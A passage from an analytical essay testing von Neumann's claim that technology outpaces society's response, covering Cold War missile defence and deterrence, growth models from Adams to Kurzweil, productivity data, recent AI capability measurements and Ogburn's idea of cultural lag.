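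The magazine then imagined a better radar and showed how each improvement led to another difficulty. A radar with a range of a thousand miles or more may also detect thousands of false targets, because the attacker can blow up the spent booster rocket and let the pieces fly along with the warhead. Even if the defender picks out the right object, an error of 1% at a range of 1,000 miles puts the interceptor ten miles off, so it needs a hydrogen bomb to be sure of destroying the warhead. Waiting until the warhead is closer improves the aim but moves the nuclear explosion to between twenty and fifty miles above an American city. A chain of radars reaching beyond the North Pole might give twenty minutes' warning, which would not stop the attack but would be long enough for the United States to launch its own missiles and send in the bombers already in the air.

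Cost was the other obstacle. The magazine estimated that 500 Soviet missiles would cost $250 million, and a defence against them tens of billions. If the defence cost $20 billion, the defender would pay eighty times as much as the attacker. These estimates deserve some suspicion, since the magazine was campaigning for more spending on bombers and missiles, and missiles turned out to be more expensive than people expected. Wohlstetter mentions one whose estimated cost rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. At $2 million each, the 500 missiles would cost $1 billion, and the defender would still pay twenty times as much as the attacker.

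A Bell Laboratories history of the American missile defense project, included in the online document collection *Cold War/World War III (1945-1992)*, runs from the first Nike-II concepts in 1955 to the Safeguard system in 1975. Work began two years before the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in 1957, yet the response still came some eighteen years after that test. Safeguard protected a field of missile silos in North Dakota and no cities, and the Army shut most of it down within months.

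The main reason for this outcome was that the attacker could adapt to the defence, not that the work was slow. In 1968 Hans Bethe, who had worked on implosion with von Neumann, and Richard Garwin explained in Scientific American that an attacker could defeat such a defence with cheap penetration aids. These included light decoys, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that blind it. The attacker could design them after seeing what the defender had built, so a faster defender would only have prompted the attacker to build the next decoy sooner. On this evidence, von Neumann was too hopeful in writing as though people could devise specific countermeasures if they had enough time. They have not yet devised one that can protect cities against a large missile attack.

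In 1964 Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, who had directed research at the Pentagon, wrote that both superpowers had grown steadily stronger and steadily less secure. They saw no technical solution. In a 1970 book, York worried most about reaction time. He argued that as warning shrank to minutes, the decision to launch was passing from statesmen to junior officers and would eventually pass to machines. His worry is close to von Neumann's point about the fifty tricks, but York also saw that automation, the obvious remedy for slow reactions, was itself dangerous.

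The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much of this reasoning in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side two small defended sites. A 1974 protocol cut this to one. Unusually, the treaty limited the countermeasure and left most of the weapons in place, because each government had come to regard the other's defence as a threat to its own ability to hit back.

Edward Teller did not accept that the problem was insoluble. Making the case for missile defence in the 1980s, he pointed to a 1984 test in which an American device, with help from radar, hit an approaching rocket 100 miles up. A single hit on a target launched by the testers themselves is little evidence of how a defence would perform against thousands of rockets. Teller acknowledged that a nuclear crisis might be over "in practically no time". He wanted computers in the defence because without them it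 could hardly work against a massive attack, and he thought they might keep track of thousands of rockets and many more decoys.

The United States left the treaty in 2002. It now keeps interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Between 1999 and 2023 they hit their targets in a little over half of their intercept tests, under conditions that the testers largely controlled. If each interceptor succeeds half the time, firing four at every warhead gives a 94% chance of hitting it, provided the misses are independent of each other. That may be worth having against five warheads, but defending against five hundred would take 2,000 interceptors, and about thirty warheads would still get through.

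### Deterrence as an answer to weapons nobody has yet invented

Brodie had suggested a way around the problem within months of Hiroshima. *Atomic Power and World Order* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a Yale draft dated 15 February, already had a chapter with the same title as his essay. Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only of an aggressor who need not fear retaliation. If the victim can hit back, the aggressor gains no great advantage by destroying the victim's cities a few hours or days before losing its own. Armed forces had so far existed mainly to win wars, but Brodie wrote of the military establishment that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

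Deterrence, unlike a countermeasure, does not depend on knowing what the danger is. An interceptor has to cope with a particular warhead and its decoys, whereas a threat to retaliate applies equally to a bomber, a missile or a device nobody has thought of yet, as long as the other side expects enough of the threatened force to survive. Brodie added that retaliation need not be certain. A good chance of it, or even the aggressor's belief in a good chance, would be enough, because the aggressor acts on what it predicts. If he was right, von Neumann's comparison between the speed of inventions and the speed of specific countermeasures is much weaker, because the defender can leave most of the fifty tricks unanswered and still be fairly safe.

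Wohlstetter agreed with the principle but criticized the complacency it had produced. By 1958 most commentators assumed that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. He argued that a force deters only if it can survive an attack designed to destroy it and then strike back. One outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so an enemy can learn very little from the size of a force before the attack.

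Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if each bomber stood at a separate base in an extremely strong shelter, any one of them had about one chance in a million of surviving.

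A minor invention can have a large effect because the chances of clearing each hurdle multiply. If, for illustration, 80% of bombers clear each of the five wartime hurdles, about 33 out of 100 complete their mission. If the enemy then improves its radar so that only 8% get past the defences, and everything else stays the same, the number falls to about three. This modest advance removes nine-tenths of the deterrent, even though the bomber force looks the same on the airfield.

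A country with a protected second strike still has to devise specific countermeasures, but it devises them for its weapons instead of its cities, which is much easier. A silo or a submarine can withstand or avoid attacks that a city can't, and only a fraction of the country's weapons need to survive. In 1959 RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recommended scattering bombers to more airfields, keeping some B-52s in the air during emergencies, and building more missiles in hardened shelters. Each measure had a weakness. For every base added through dispersal, the enemy needed only one more missile. Airborne alert was expensive for aircraft built for speed and range. Many people believed that a third of American bombers were in the air and ready for combat at all times, but according to Wohlstetter the bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about 4% of the time, often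 without bombs.

Submarines with Polaris missiles, which the Navy first deployed in 1960, solved most of the problem of survival because an enemy could not find them. Wohlstetter had warned against expecting miracles from Polaris, and he was right that other problems remained, such as getting an order to a submerged boat. But missile submarines have stayed effective longer than most of the devices in this history. Sensors have improved for sixty years without, as far as anyone has shown publicly, making the submarines easy to destroy all at once. A good countermeasure can evidently keep working through many rounds of invention, and the simple ratio of response time to interval does not capture this.

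Deterrence also works only against certain dangers. Brodie assumed that the victim would know who had attacked, which was reasonable with two or three great powers but much less so for a danger that anyone could release. He admitted that irresponsible or desperate rulers might come to power again, and hoped that at least their generals would weigh the consequences. Deterrence offers no protection against an accident. The consequences of failure would also have been enormous. According to Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, the American war plan that took effect in April 1961 provided for launching 1,459 weapons at an hour's warning. Conservative estimates put the dead at 175 million Russians and Chinese, not counting deaths from fallout or fire.

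### Did von Neumann want a preventive war?

A country that cannot develop countermeasures in time can arm faster than its enemy, or attack before the enemy has weapons that need countering. Many accounts say that von Neumann favoured both, but the evidence is better for one than for the other.

In 1951 von Neumann wrote in favor of rapid armament to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission who later became its chairman. In the passage that biographers quote, he called a total war with the Soviet Union very probable and a maximum rate of armament therefore imperative. This fits Ulam's recollection that von Neumann expected a calamity soon. In the passage he discusses building weapons and does not recommend using them first.

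The famous line about preventive war is less well sourced. It comes from an article in Life magazine in February 1957, a few weeks after von Neumann's death. According to the article, he said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, why not one o'clock. Life did not say who heard the remark or on what occasion. It may well be genuine, and it sounds like a man who enjoyed shocking people at dinner, but it is a reporter's version published seven years later.

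Field goes further and presents the position as game theory. In his account, von Neumann saw the nuclear confrontation as a Prisoner's Dilemma and concluded that immediate attack was the only defensible policy. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Field cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg and one other source for this account, but does not quote von Neumann on the point. It seems likely that von Neumann supported preventive war around 1950, but it is much less certain that he derived this position from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which mathematicians had only begun to study in 1950.

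He would not have been unusual in holding this view. Field lists Bertrand Russell, the physicist Leo Szilard and the mathematician John Williams of RAND among those who called for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union, and in 1950 the Secretary of the Navy spoke of the United States becoming the first "aggressor for peace". But in 1954 only 13% of Americans agreed that the country should go to war while it still had the advantage. That autumn Eisenhower approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war, and in October he named von Neumann to the Atomic Energy Commission.

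The Fortune essay does not call for an attack. Von Neumann wrote that eliminating war would be a much more satisfactory solution than banning technologies, though he doubted that people would manage it, and he put what hope he had in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He may have changed his mind once the Soviet Union had fusion weapons, or he may have felt that a serving commissioner could not say in a business magazine what he said in private.

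Neither rapid armament nor preventive war follows easily from von Neumann's argument. Rapid armament shortens a country's response time, but each new weapon is another danger for the other side, which arms in return. The interval between inventions then shrinks for both, possibly by more than the response time does. Preventive war is supposed to stop the inventions at their source, but there would always be another source. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, saw this in 1946 when he wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would let no power outside its firm alliances make nuclear weapons. A country that followed this policy would have to be ready to attack again whenever another state began work on a bomb.

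The case for striking first also depends on technology. The table's illustrative rankings run from 1, the worst outcome for one side, to 4, the best.

| What the two sides do | If an attack can destroy the other's weapons | If enough weapons survive an attack |
|---|---|---|
| We attack, they wait | 4 | 3 |
| Both wait | 3 | 4 |
| Both attack | 2 | 2 |
| We wait, they attack | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, attacking is better whatever the other side does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the last column, waiting is better if the other side waits, and attacking is better only for a side that expects to be attacked. Protected weapons thus change the game from one whose only solution is mutual attack to one in which mutual restraint is stable, provided each side expects the other to hold back.

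Field doubts that this rescues deterrence. A government that cares only about its own survival gains nothing from retaliating once its cities are gone, so a selfish and rational enemy should not believe the threat. He concludes that deterrence worked because people are not wholly selfish or rational. His logic has some force, but Brodie's remark about prediction weakens it considerably. An attacker who sees a one-in-five chance that the victim will retaliate, out of anger or because a rigid war plan leaves no alternative, has an entirely selfish reason not to attack.

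The temptation to strike first returned when one side's weapons looked vulnerable. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had almost no intercontinental missiles, and an American intelligence estimate that September put the number ready for use at four. During the Berlin crisis, Kennedy considered a plan to destroy the Soviet force in a first strike, but he did not order the attack. Carl Kaysen, the adviser who drew up the plan, estimated that between five and thirteen million Americans might die, and that a few surviving Soviet weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago.

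## Whether technology is accelerating

Von Neumann asserted in one sentence, without figures, that technology was accelerating. The American historian Henry Adams had tried to measure this acceleration half a century earlier. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he measured progress by coal because people in the nineteenth century commonly judged it by coal output. He estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

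Adams's estimate that power from coal doubled six times in sixty years holds up well. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase, and he estimated that people were getting three to four times as much power from each ton by the end of the period. Tonnage would therefore have had to grow sixteen to twenty-one times, and modern estimates of world coal use put the growth at about sixteenfold. His example of the ocean steamer is weaker because it applies the law without testing it. He took the 30,000 horsepower that could carry a passenger across the ocean in 1905 and halved it every ten years to reach 234 horsepower for 1835. The Great Western, which began crossing the Atlantic in 1838, had about 750 horsepower, so the doubling time was nearer twelve or thirteen years.

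Adams had no statistics for the years before 1820, so he guessed, suggesting a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century. He remarked that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". But the period matters a great deal, because only a longer doubling time in the past would show that the rate of growth had increased, and he had no data for that earlier period.

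Adams also applied his ten-year rule to the bombs that made him nervous near officials in Paris, writing that at the current rate they would double in force and number every ten years. Five doublings would have made the bombs of 1955 about 32 times as strong as those of 1905. The actual increase was a factor of billions, from a few kilograms of explosive to the equivalent of ten million tons of TNT in the American test of 1952. Explosive force then levelled off. The largest bomb ever exploded is still the Soviet one of 1961, at about fifty million tons, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. This record leaves out von Neumann's "minor inventions", such as better decoys, because they don't add to a bomb's force.

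Adams thought that another generation of such growth "would require a new social mind". He believed the human mind had always reacted successfully to new forces and saw no proof that it would now fail, "but it would need to jump". This was more hopeful than von Neumann's view that habits hardly change.

### Computing power since 1945

Von Neumann estimated in "Defense in Atomic War" that computing capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945. The total increase this implies depends heavily on how close to doubling the yearly growth was. Over ten years, exact doubling gives a factor of 1,024, but growth of 90% a year gives only about 613. He also knew of one case in which capacity had increased three or four thousandfold since 1946, which means it doubled about every nine months.

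Von Neumann did not explain what he meant by "over-all capacity". The ENIAC could do several hundred multiplications a second, and the NORC, which IBM built for the Navy in 1954, could do about 15,000 operations a second. A single machine had therefore become perhaps forty times faster, far short of a thousand. But there were almost no computers besides the ENIAC in 1945, and by 1955 there were a couple of hundred in the United States. His thousandfold increase is believable if he was counting all the machines together.

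Later researchers have reconstructed the history of computing more carefully. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure used. He found that progress sped up sharply around the Second World War. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues (2011) measured how many computations a machine could do with one kilowatt-hour of electricity. They found that the number doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, which amounts to about forty doublings, or roughly a trillionfold gain.

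Von Neumann was right that computing was growing extremely fast, and he wrote soon after that growth had sped up. The doubling time then stayed roughly steady for decades. This counts as continued acceleration if the word means growing absolute gains, but not if it means a rising percentage growth rate.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth, a quantity increases by a larger amount each year but by the same percentage. If *N* is the quantity and *r* its growth rate, then d*N*/d*t* = *rN*, and the doubling time is always ln 2/*r*. A quantity that doubles every eight years may become enormous, but it is finite on every date.

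Now suppose that the first doubling takes 8 years, the next 4, then 2, then 1, and so on. However many doublings there are, they take no more than 16 years in total, because each takes half of the time left before year 16. The first takes 8 of the 16 years, the second takes 4 of the remaining 8, and the third takes 2 of the remaining 4.

| Doublings | Size (starting from 1) | Years needed if each doubling takes 8 | Years needed if each takes half as long as the last |
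|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 80 | 15.98 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 160 | 15.99998 |

This is hyperbolic growth, which arises when the relative growth rate is proportional to the size of the quantity, so that d*N*/d*t* = *cN*². Dividing by *N*² and integrating gives 1/*N* = 1/*N*₀ − *ct*, where *N*₀ is the starting size. The right-hand side falls to zero at *t* = 1/(*cN*₀), where *N* becomes infinite. For the numbers in the table, *N* = 16/(16 − *t*).

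Doubling times can keep shrinking without growth becoming infinite at any date. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 years, and the *n*th takes 12/*n* years, the total time grows without limit, although about 2,300 doublings fit into the first century. Adams suggested a similar pattern, a "formula of squares" in which the force of each century is the square of the last. Starting from 2, that gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This growth is faster than exponential, but the force is finite in every century.

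Real quantities can't become infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail before the date at which it predicts infinity. Von Neumann's argument doesn't require hyperbolic growth. Steady doubling is enough for technology to outpace society's response, as it was for the bicycle thieves to overtake the locksmiths.

### The population formula for 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic formula came from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three engineers at the University of Illinois. Their 1960 paper in Science, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", was named for the date on which the human population would become infinite according to their formula.

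They began with the usual view that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. People, however, can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and feeding itself, in which case its growth rate would rise with its size. They wrote the rate as *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), which for *k* = 1 is the hyperbolic equation above. Then they fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

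*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The typical deviation was about 7%, which is a very good fit for data spanning two thousand years. The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling should take about half the time left until the final date. The decimal 0.87 falls in the middle of November, but the uncertainty was five and a half years either way, so the choice of Friday, 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke.

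Their printed value of *a*₀, 5.5 × 10⁻¹², does not agree with their other constants. The formula requires about 4.3 × 10⁻¹², and they apparently left out an exponent. The error does not affect the forecast, which one can compare with the United Nations' current population estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
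| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, the population forecast looked too low. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms noted that the population in 1994, halfway to the final date, was higher than forecast. By 2010, the formula's figure was more than 50% too high.

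The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than total population did. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, while the formula required it to keep rising. Von Foerster and his colleagues had thought that only deliberate control could stop the growth, and that this would mean limiting families to just over two children. World fertility has since come close to that level, mostly because couples chose to have fewer children. A larger population could still produce more technology, but after the 1960s technological advances no longer made the population grow faster.

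The formula also fails when run backwards. It puts the first human being, with *N* = 1, more than 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Fitting a hundred generations did not make it accurate for the remote past or for the next fifty years.

### The best case for Kurzweil's law

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who cites von Neumann as a forerunner, made the most ambitious claim that technology is accelerating. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more useful, it also attracts more money and talent, which can raise the growth rate itself.

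His best evidence is the amount of computation that a thousand dollars buys. He traced it through five kinds of machine: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one kind neared its limits, engineers moved to another, and the overall trend continued. By his figures, the amount doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. This answers a simple version of the objection that every technology runs into limits, because the limits of vacuum tubes did not stop progress in computing.

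Falling AI prices are further evidence of acceleration. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. In a later issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. That matches the fastest case von Neumann knew of in 1955, but much of the growth comes from companies buying more chips, not only better ones.

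Kurzweil's forecast for hardware has been less accurate. He expected that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. A leading consumer graphics card of that time cost about $1,600 and did about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, almost 400 times fewer per dollar than he expected. Even with the lower-precision arithmetic that AI programs can use, the shortfall is about fiftyfold. Computing power per dollar kept growing, but its doubling time did not keep shrinking.

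He also made a much broader claim, that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The number comes from assuming that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the ten decades add up to 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 decades, or about 20,000 years. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has a unit for measuring overall progress. The price of computation can't serve as one, since a computer a thousand times faster does not make housing or medicine a thousand times better.

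### S-curves and the choice of milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, objected that growth of this kind normally follows an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic equation, d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*M*), where *M* is an upper limit. While *N* is far below *M*, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is almost identical to an exponential, so someone who sees only the early years cannot tell the two apart. Halfway to the limit, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and after that the yearly increase also gets smaller.

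Adams had anticipated the objection. He allowed that if progress behaved like a vegetable, "it must reach its limits of growth", but he also recalled that two generations had waited, with John Stuart Mill, for a stationary period that never came. Kurzweil similarly replies that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one begins in time to continue the growth. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the whole chain of technologies has a limit of its own, which the early part of the curve can't show.

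Modis tried to settle the question with a much longer record. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen lists of milestones from the big bang to the present and used the gaps between them to estimate how fast complexity was growing. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve, preferred the logistic, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked. His analysis also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, which seems a lot to infer from a few dozen turning points.

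Kurzweil used some of the same material to show the opposite. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago it had happened, using logarithmic scales on both axes, and got a nearly straight line running down to the present. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis complained that the data could not support this use because they depended on people's judgment of what counts as a milestone.

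Such a line can appear without any acceleration. Suppose a woman lists the main events of her life as having happened 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago. Each gap is half the one before, and the series ends today. She remembers recent years in more detail, so she picks more events from them. If she makes a new list the same way in ten years, the series will end on that day instead. A list of milestones from the big bang to the internet has the same weakness, because historians know more about recent inventions and can't yet tell which will matter.

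Some of the long-run acceleration is surely real. Hundreds of thousands of years separate the first stone tools from the first control of fire, and no choice of milestones could make the twentieth century look that slow. But von Neumann's premise is about the present, and milestones can't show whether the pace is still rising.

### Innovations per head

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner used a larger list and found that innovation per person was declining. He took more than 7,000 important innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and had fallen by the early 2000s to about seven innovations per billion people per year, roughly the same as in 1600. American patents per person peaked in 1915.

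Huebner measured innovations per person, but von Neumann's argument depends on the total number. The world had about half a billion people in 1600 and about six and a half billion in 2005. At a rate of seven innovations per billion people per year, there would be three or four innovations a year in 1600 and about forty-five in 2005. The average interval between them would shrink from more than three months to about eight days, even though the rate per person stayed the same.

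His count may also understate recent invention, the opposite of the fault in the lists of milestones, because historians may leave out inventions whose importance they can't yet judge. It also gives the transistor the same weight as a better kind of steel.

### Productivity and the effort behind each gain

Economists avoid the problem of choosing inventions by measuring what people produce. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Robert Gordon (2016) found that output per hour in the United States grew by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and about 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. At the first rate it doubles in about 25 years, and at the second in about 43. He also estimated the part of growth that more capital and better-educated workers can't explain, which economists use as a rough measure of innovation. It grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and, after a brief revival during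 the internet boom, by 0.4% a year from 2004 to 2014.

Gordon's explanation is that electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed daily life in ways that can happen only once, such as when a house first gets indoor plumbing. Computers greatly changed entertainment and communication but had less effect on food, clothing or transport.

His figures are strong evidence against Kurzweil's idea of general acceleration. They are weaker evidence against von Neumann, because productivity statistics capture little of the kind of change he feared. The hydrogen bomb, for example, put every city on earth in danger but did not make factories more efficient. Productivity may also rise only long after an invention, once firms have reorganised around it, and this delay is a sign that people adjust slowly.

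Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) asked what each gain costs. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* they treated growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. It held for decades, but by 2014 each doubling took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, a country must double its research effort every thirteen years just to keep growth steady.

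Adams had noticed the same increase in effort but interpreted it differently. He took the growth in the number of minds "engaged in pursuing force", from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, as a sign of how strongly force attracted them. According to Bloom and his co-authors, the added minds were also needed to keep up the pace. If they are right, Kurzweil was wrong to suppose that acceleration sustains itself automatically. It lasts while governments and companies keep adding researchers, and it should slow when they run out of people to hire, unless machines take over some of the research.

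Their measure counts the gain from each idea in percentages, so a field that improves by the same absolute amount every year appears to be getting less productive. It also does not separate dangerous ideas from harmless ones. Chips can become harder to improve while a new use for existing chips, such as guiding a cheap drone, becomes easier to find.

### What measurements of AI add

The strongest recent evidence for acceleration comes from AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the AI would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person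 two hours, however quickly the AI finishes them.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series, which begins with models from 2019, and every 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, and at the second about 7-fold. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The doubling time since 2023 is now about 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an independent summary.

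A doubling time that falls by a third is acceleration in the strong sense, but it doesn't make the growth hyperbolic. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data far better than a hyperbola or a straight line. That comparison covers only models up to March 2025, so it leaves out much of the faster period. METR didn't fit an S-curve because it had seen no slowing, and without slowing, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the upper limit.

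The series has now reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. METR warns that values above sixteen hours are unreliable, and the last model it had added by August 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, in May. The tasks also have clearer instructions than ordinary work and are scored automatically, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

Epoch AI tracks a different measure, its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature gained 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speedup to April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The latest record, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, is above the earlier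 trend, as Bogaart and colleagues note. If the best score had risen by 14 points a year from the June 2026 record, it would have reached about 168 by then.

A steady rise of 14 points a year on the index could reflect either linear or exponential growth in AI ability. According to Globaia, which republishes the index, the scale is arbitrary: Epoch fixed one model at 130 and another at 150, and earlier scores shift when it recalculates the rest. If each point stood for an equal percentage gain in the length of tasks, a straight line on the index would mean exponential growth. The index can show that the pace changed in 2024, but it has no natural doubling time.

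It also matters whether the pace of AI progress keeps rising or rose only once. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that it rose once at each company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and progress at each was fairly linear before and after the change. He suspects that Anthropic's increase came later because it was later to train reasoning models on a large scale. If so, the two companies changed methods at different times, and forecasters should not expect another speed-up every year. His reading rests on sparse data, however, and if AI is instead already speeding up AI research, further increases should appear soon.

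A single score hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and even the two at the top of Epoch's index, like the other four, did not meet the standard it expects of an employee.

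In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that on real research work AI systems manage much shorter tasks than the METR trend implies, and that the gap is widening at 80% reliability. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

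These percentages can be roughly compared with METR's results by fitting the same kind of curve to the middle of each range. The task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time then rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. It doubles in about five months, which is close to METR's pace but from a far lower level. At 80% reliability, the task length grows only from about 13 minutes to 16, which supports Naam. The 80% figures can't be trusted, because each month has only two data points and the figures lie well outside the measured range. Still, they suggest how both sides could be right, since agents may be getting much better at occasionally finishing long tasks while staying almost as unreliable on short ones.

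### Which quantities are accelerating

| Quantity | Doubling time | Is the doubling time shrinking? |
|---|---|---|
| Power from coal, 1840–1900 | About 10 years | No, roughly steady |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour, 1946–2009 | About 1.6 years | No, roughly steady |
| World population | About 32 years in the 1960s, about 80 now | It was until the 1960s, but has lengthened since |
| American output per hour | About 25 years before 1970, about 43 after | No, it has lengthened |
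| Length of software tasks AI can do | 197 days since 2019, about 130 since 2023 | Yes, so far |

Only AI shows a doubling time that has recently shortened, and the shortening may have come in one or two steps. Technology in general is not accelerating in the strong sense, and on Gordon's measure it has slowed. Steady exponential growth in the number of new dangers would be enough for von Neumann's argument, and his own field of computing grew that way for decades after he wrote.

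None of these quantities is a count of new dangers. The public catalogue of software security flaws comes close, since each flaw needs a patch or some other countermeasure. It gained about 5,000 entries in 2005 and about 40,000 in 2024, so the yearly number doubled roughly every six years and the average interval between entries fell from under two hours to about thirteen minutes. Part of the rise comes from more people looking for and reporting flaws, and most flaws never do serious harm. No comparable public count exists for weapons, the subject von Neumann cared about most.

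## Whether society's speed of response is fixed

Von Neumann's premise that human reaction times and habits set most time scales covers things that change at very different rates. Human reflexes are much the same today as in Roman times. Habits may last a lifetime or change in a week, and a legislature may delay a bill for decades or pass one overnight. Thirty-three years before the Fortune essay, the American sociologist William Ogburn had tried to measure how long laws and customs take to catch up with machines.

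### Ogburn on factory accidents

In a 1922 book, Ogburn called this delay cultural lag. He distinguished material culture, such as machines, factories and goods, from adaptive culture, the rules, customs and institutions by which people adjust to it. When material conditions change, people keep the old rules for a while, even though those rules no longer fit. One measures the lag as the time from the change in conditions to the change in the rules.

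His main example was industrial accidents in the United States. Before power-driven machinery, there were few accidents at work, and an injured worker could sue whoever was at fault. Machines made injuries common, and lawsuits were slow and often futile. In New York, in the first decade of the twentieth century, insurers paid out on only about one in eight of the injuries employers reported to them. Workmen's compensation laws replaced lawsuits with nearly automatic payments.

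Ogburn dated the change in the law to about 1915. Dating the change in conditions was harder because nobody had counted the early accidents. He took the death rate from around 1913, roughly one per thousand workers a year, and applied it to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870. That gave an estimated 3,500 deaths that year, which he thought was more than enough to justify a law. He therefore dated the change in conditions to between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century. The same method gives about 300,000 deaths in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

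Societies can respond in less than half a century. If the need for workers' compensation arose in both Germany and the United States around 1870, German lawmakers took fourteen years to adopt a scheme, in 1884. American lawmakers took about forty-five, though they had a German model to copy for the last thirty. Once a few American states had acted, most of the others followed quickly. By Ogburn's count, the number of states with laws in force rose from five at the beginning of 1912 to forty by 1920.

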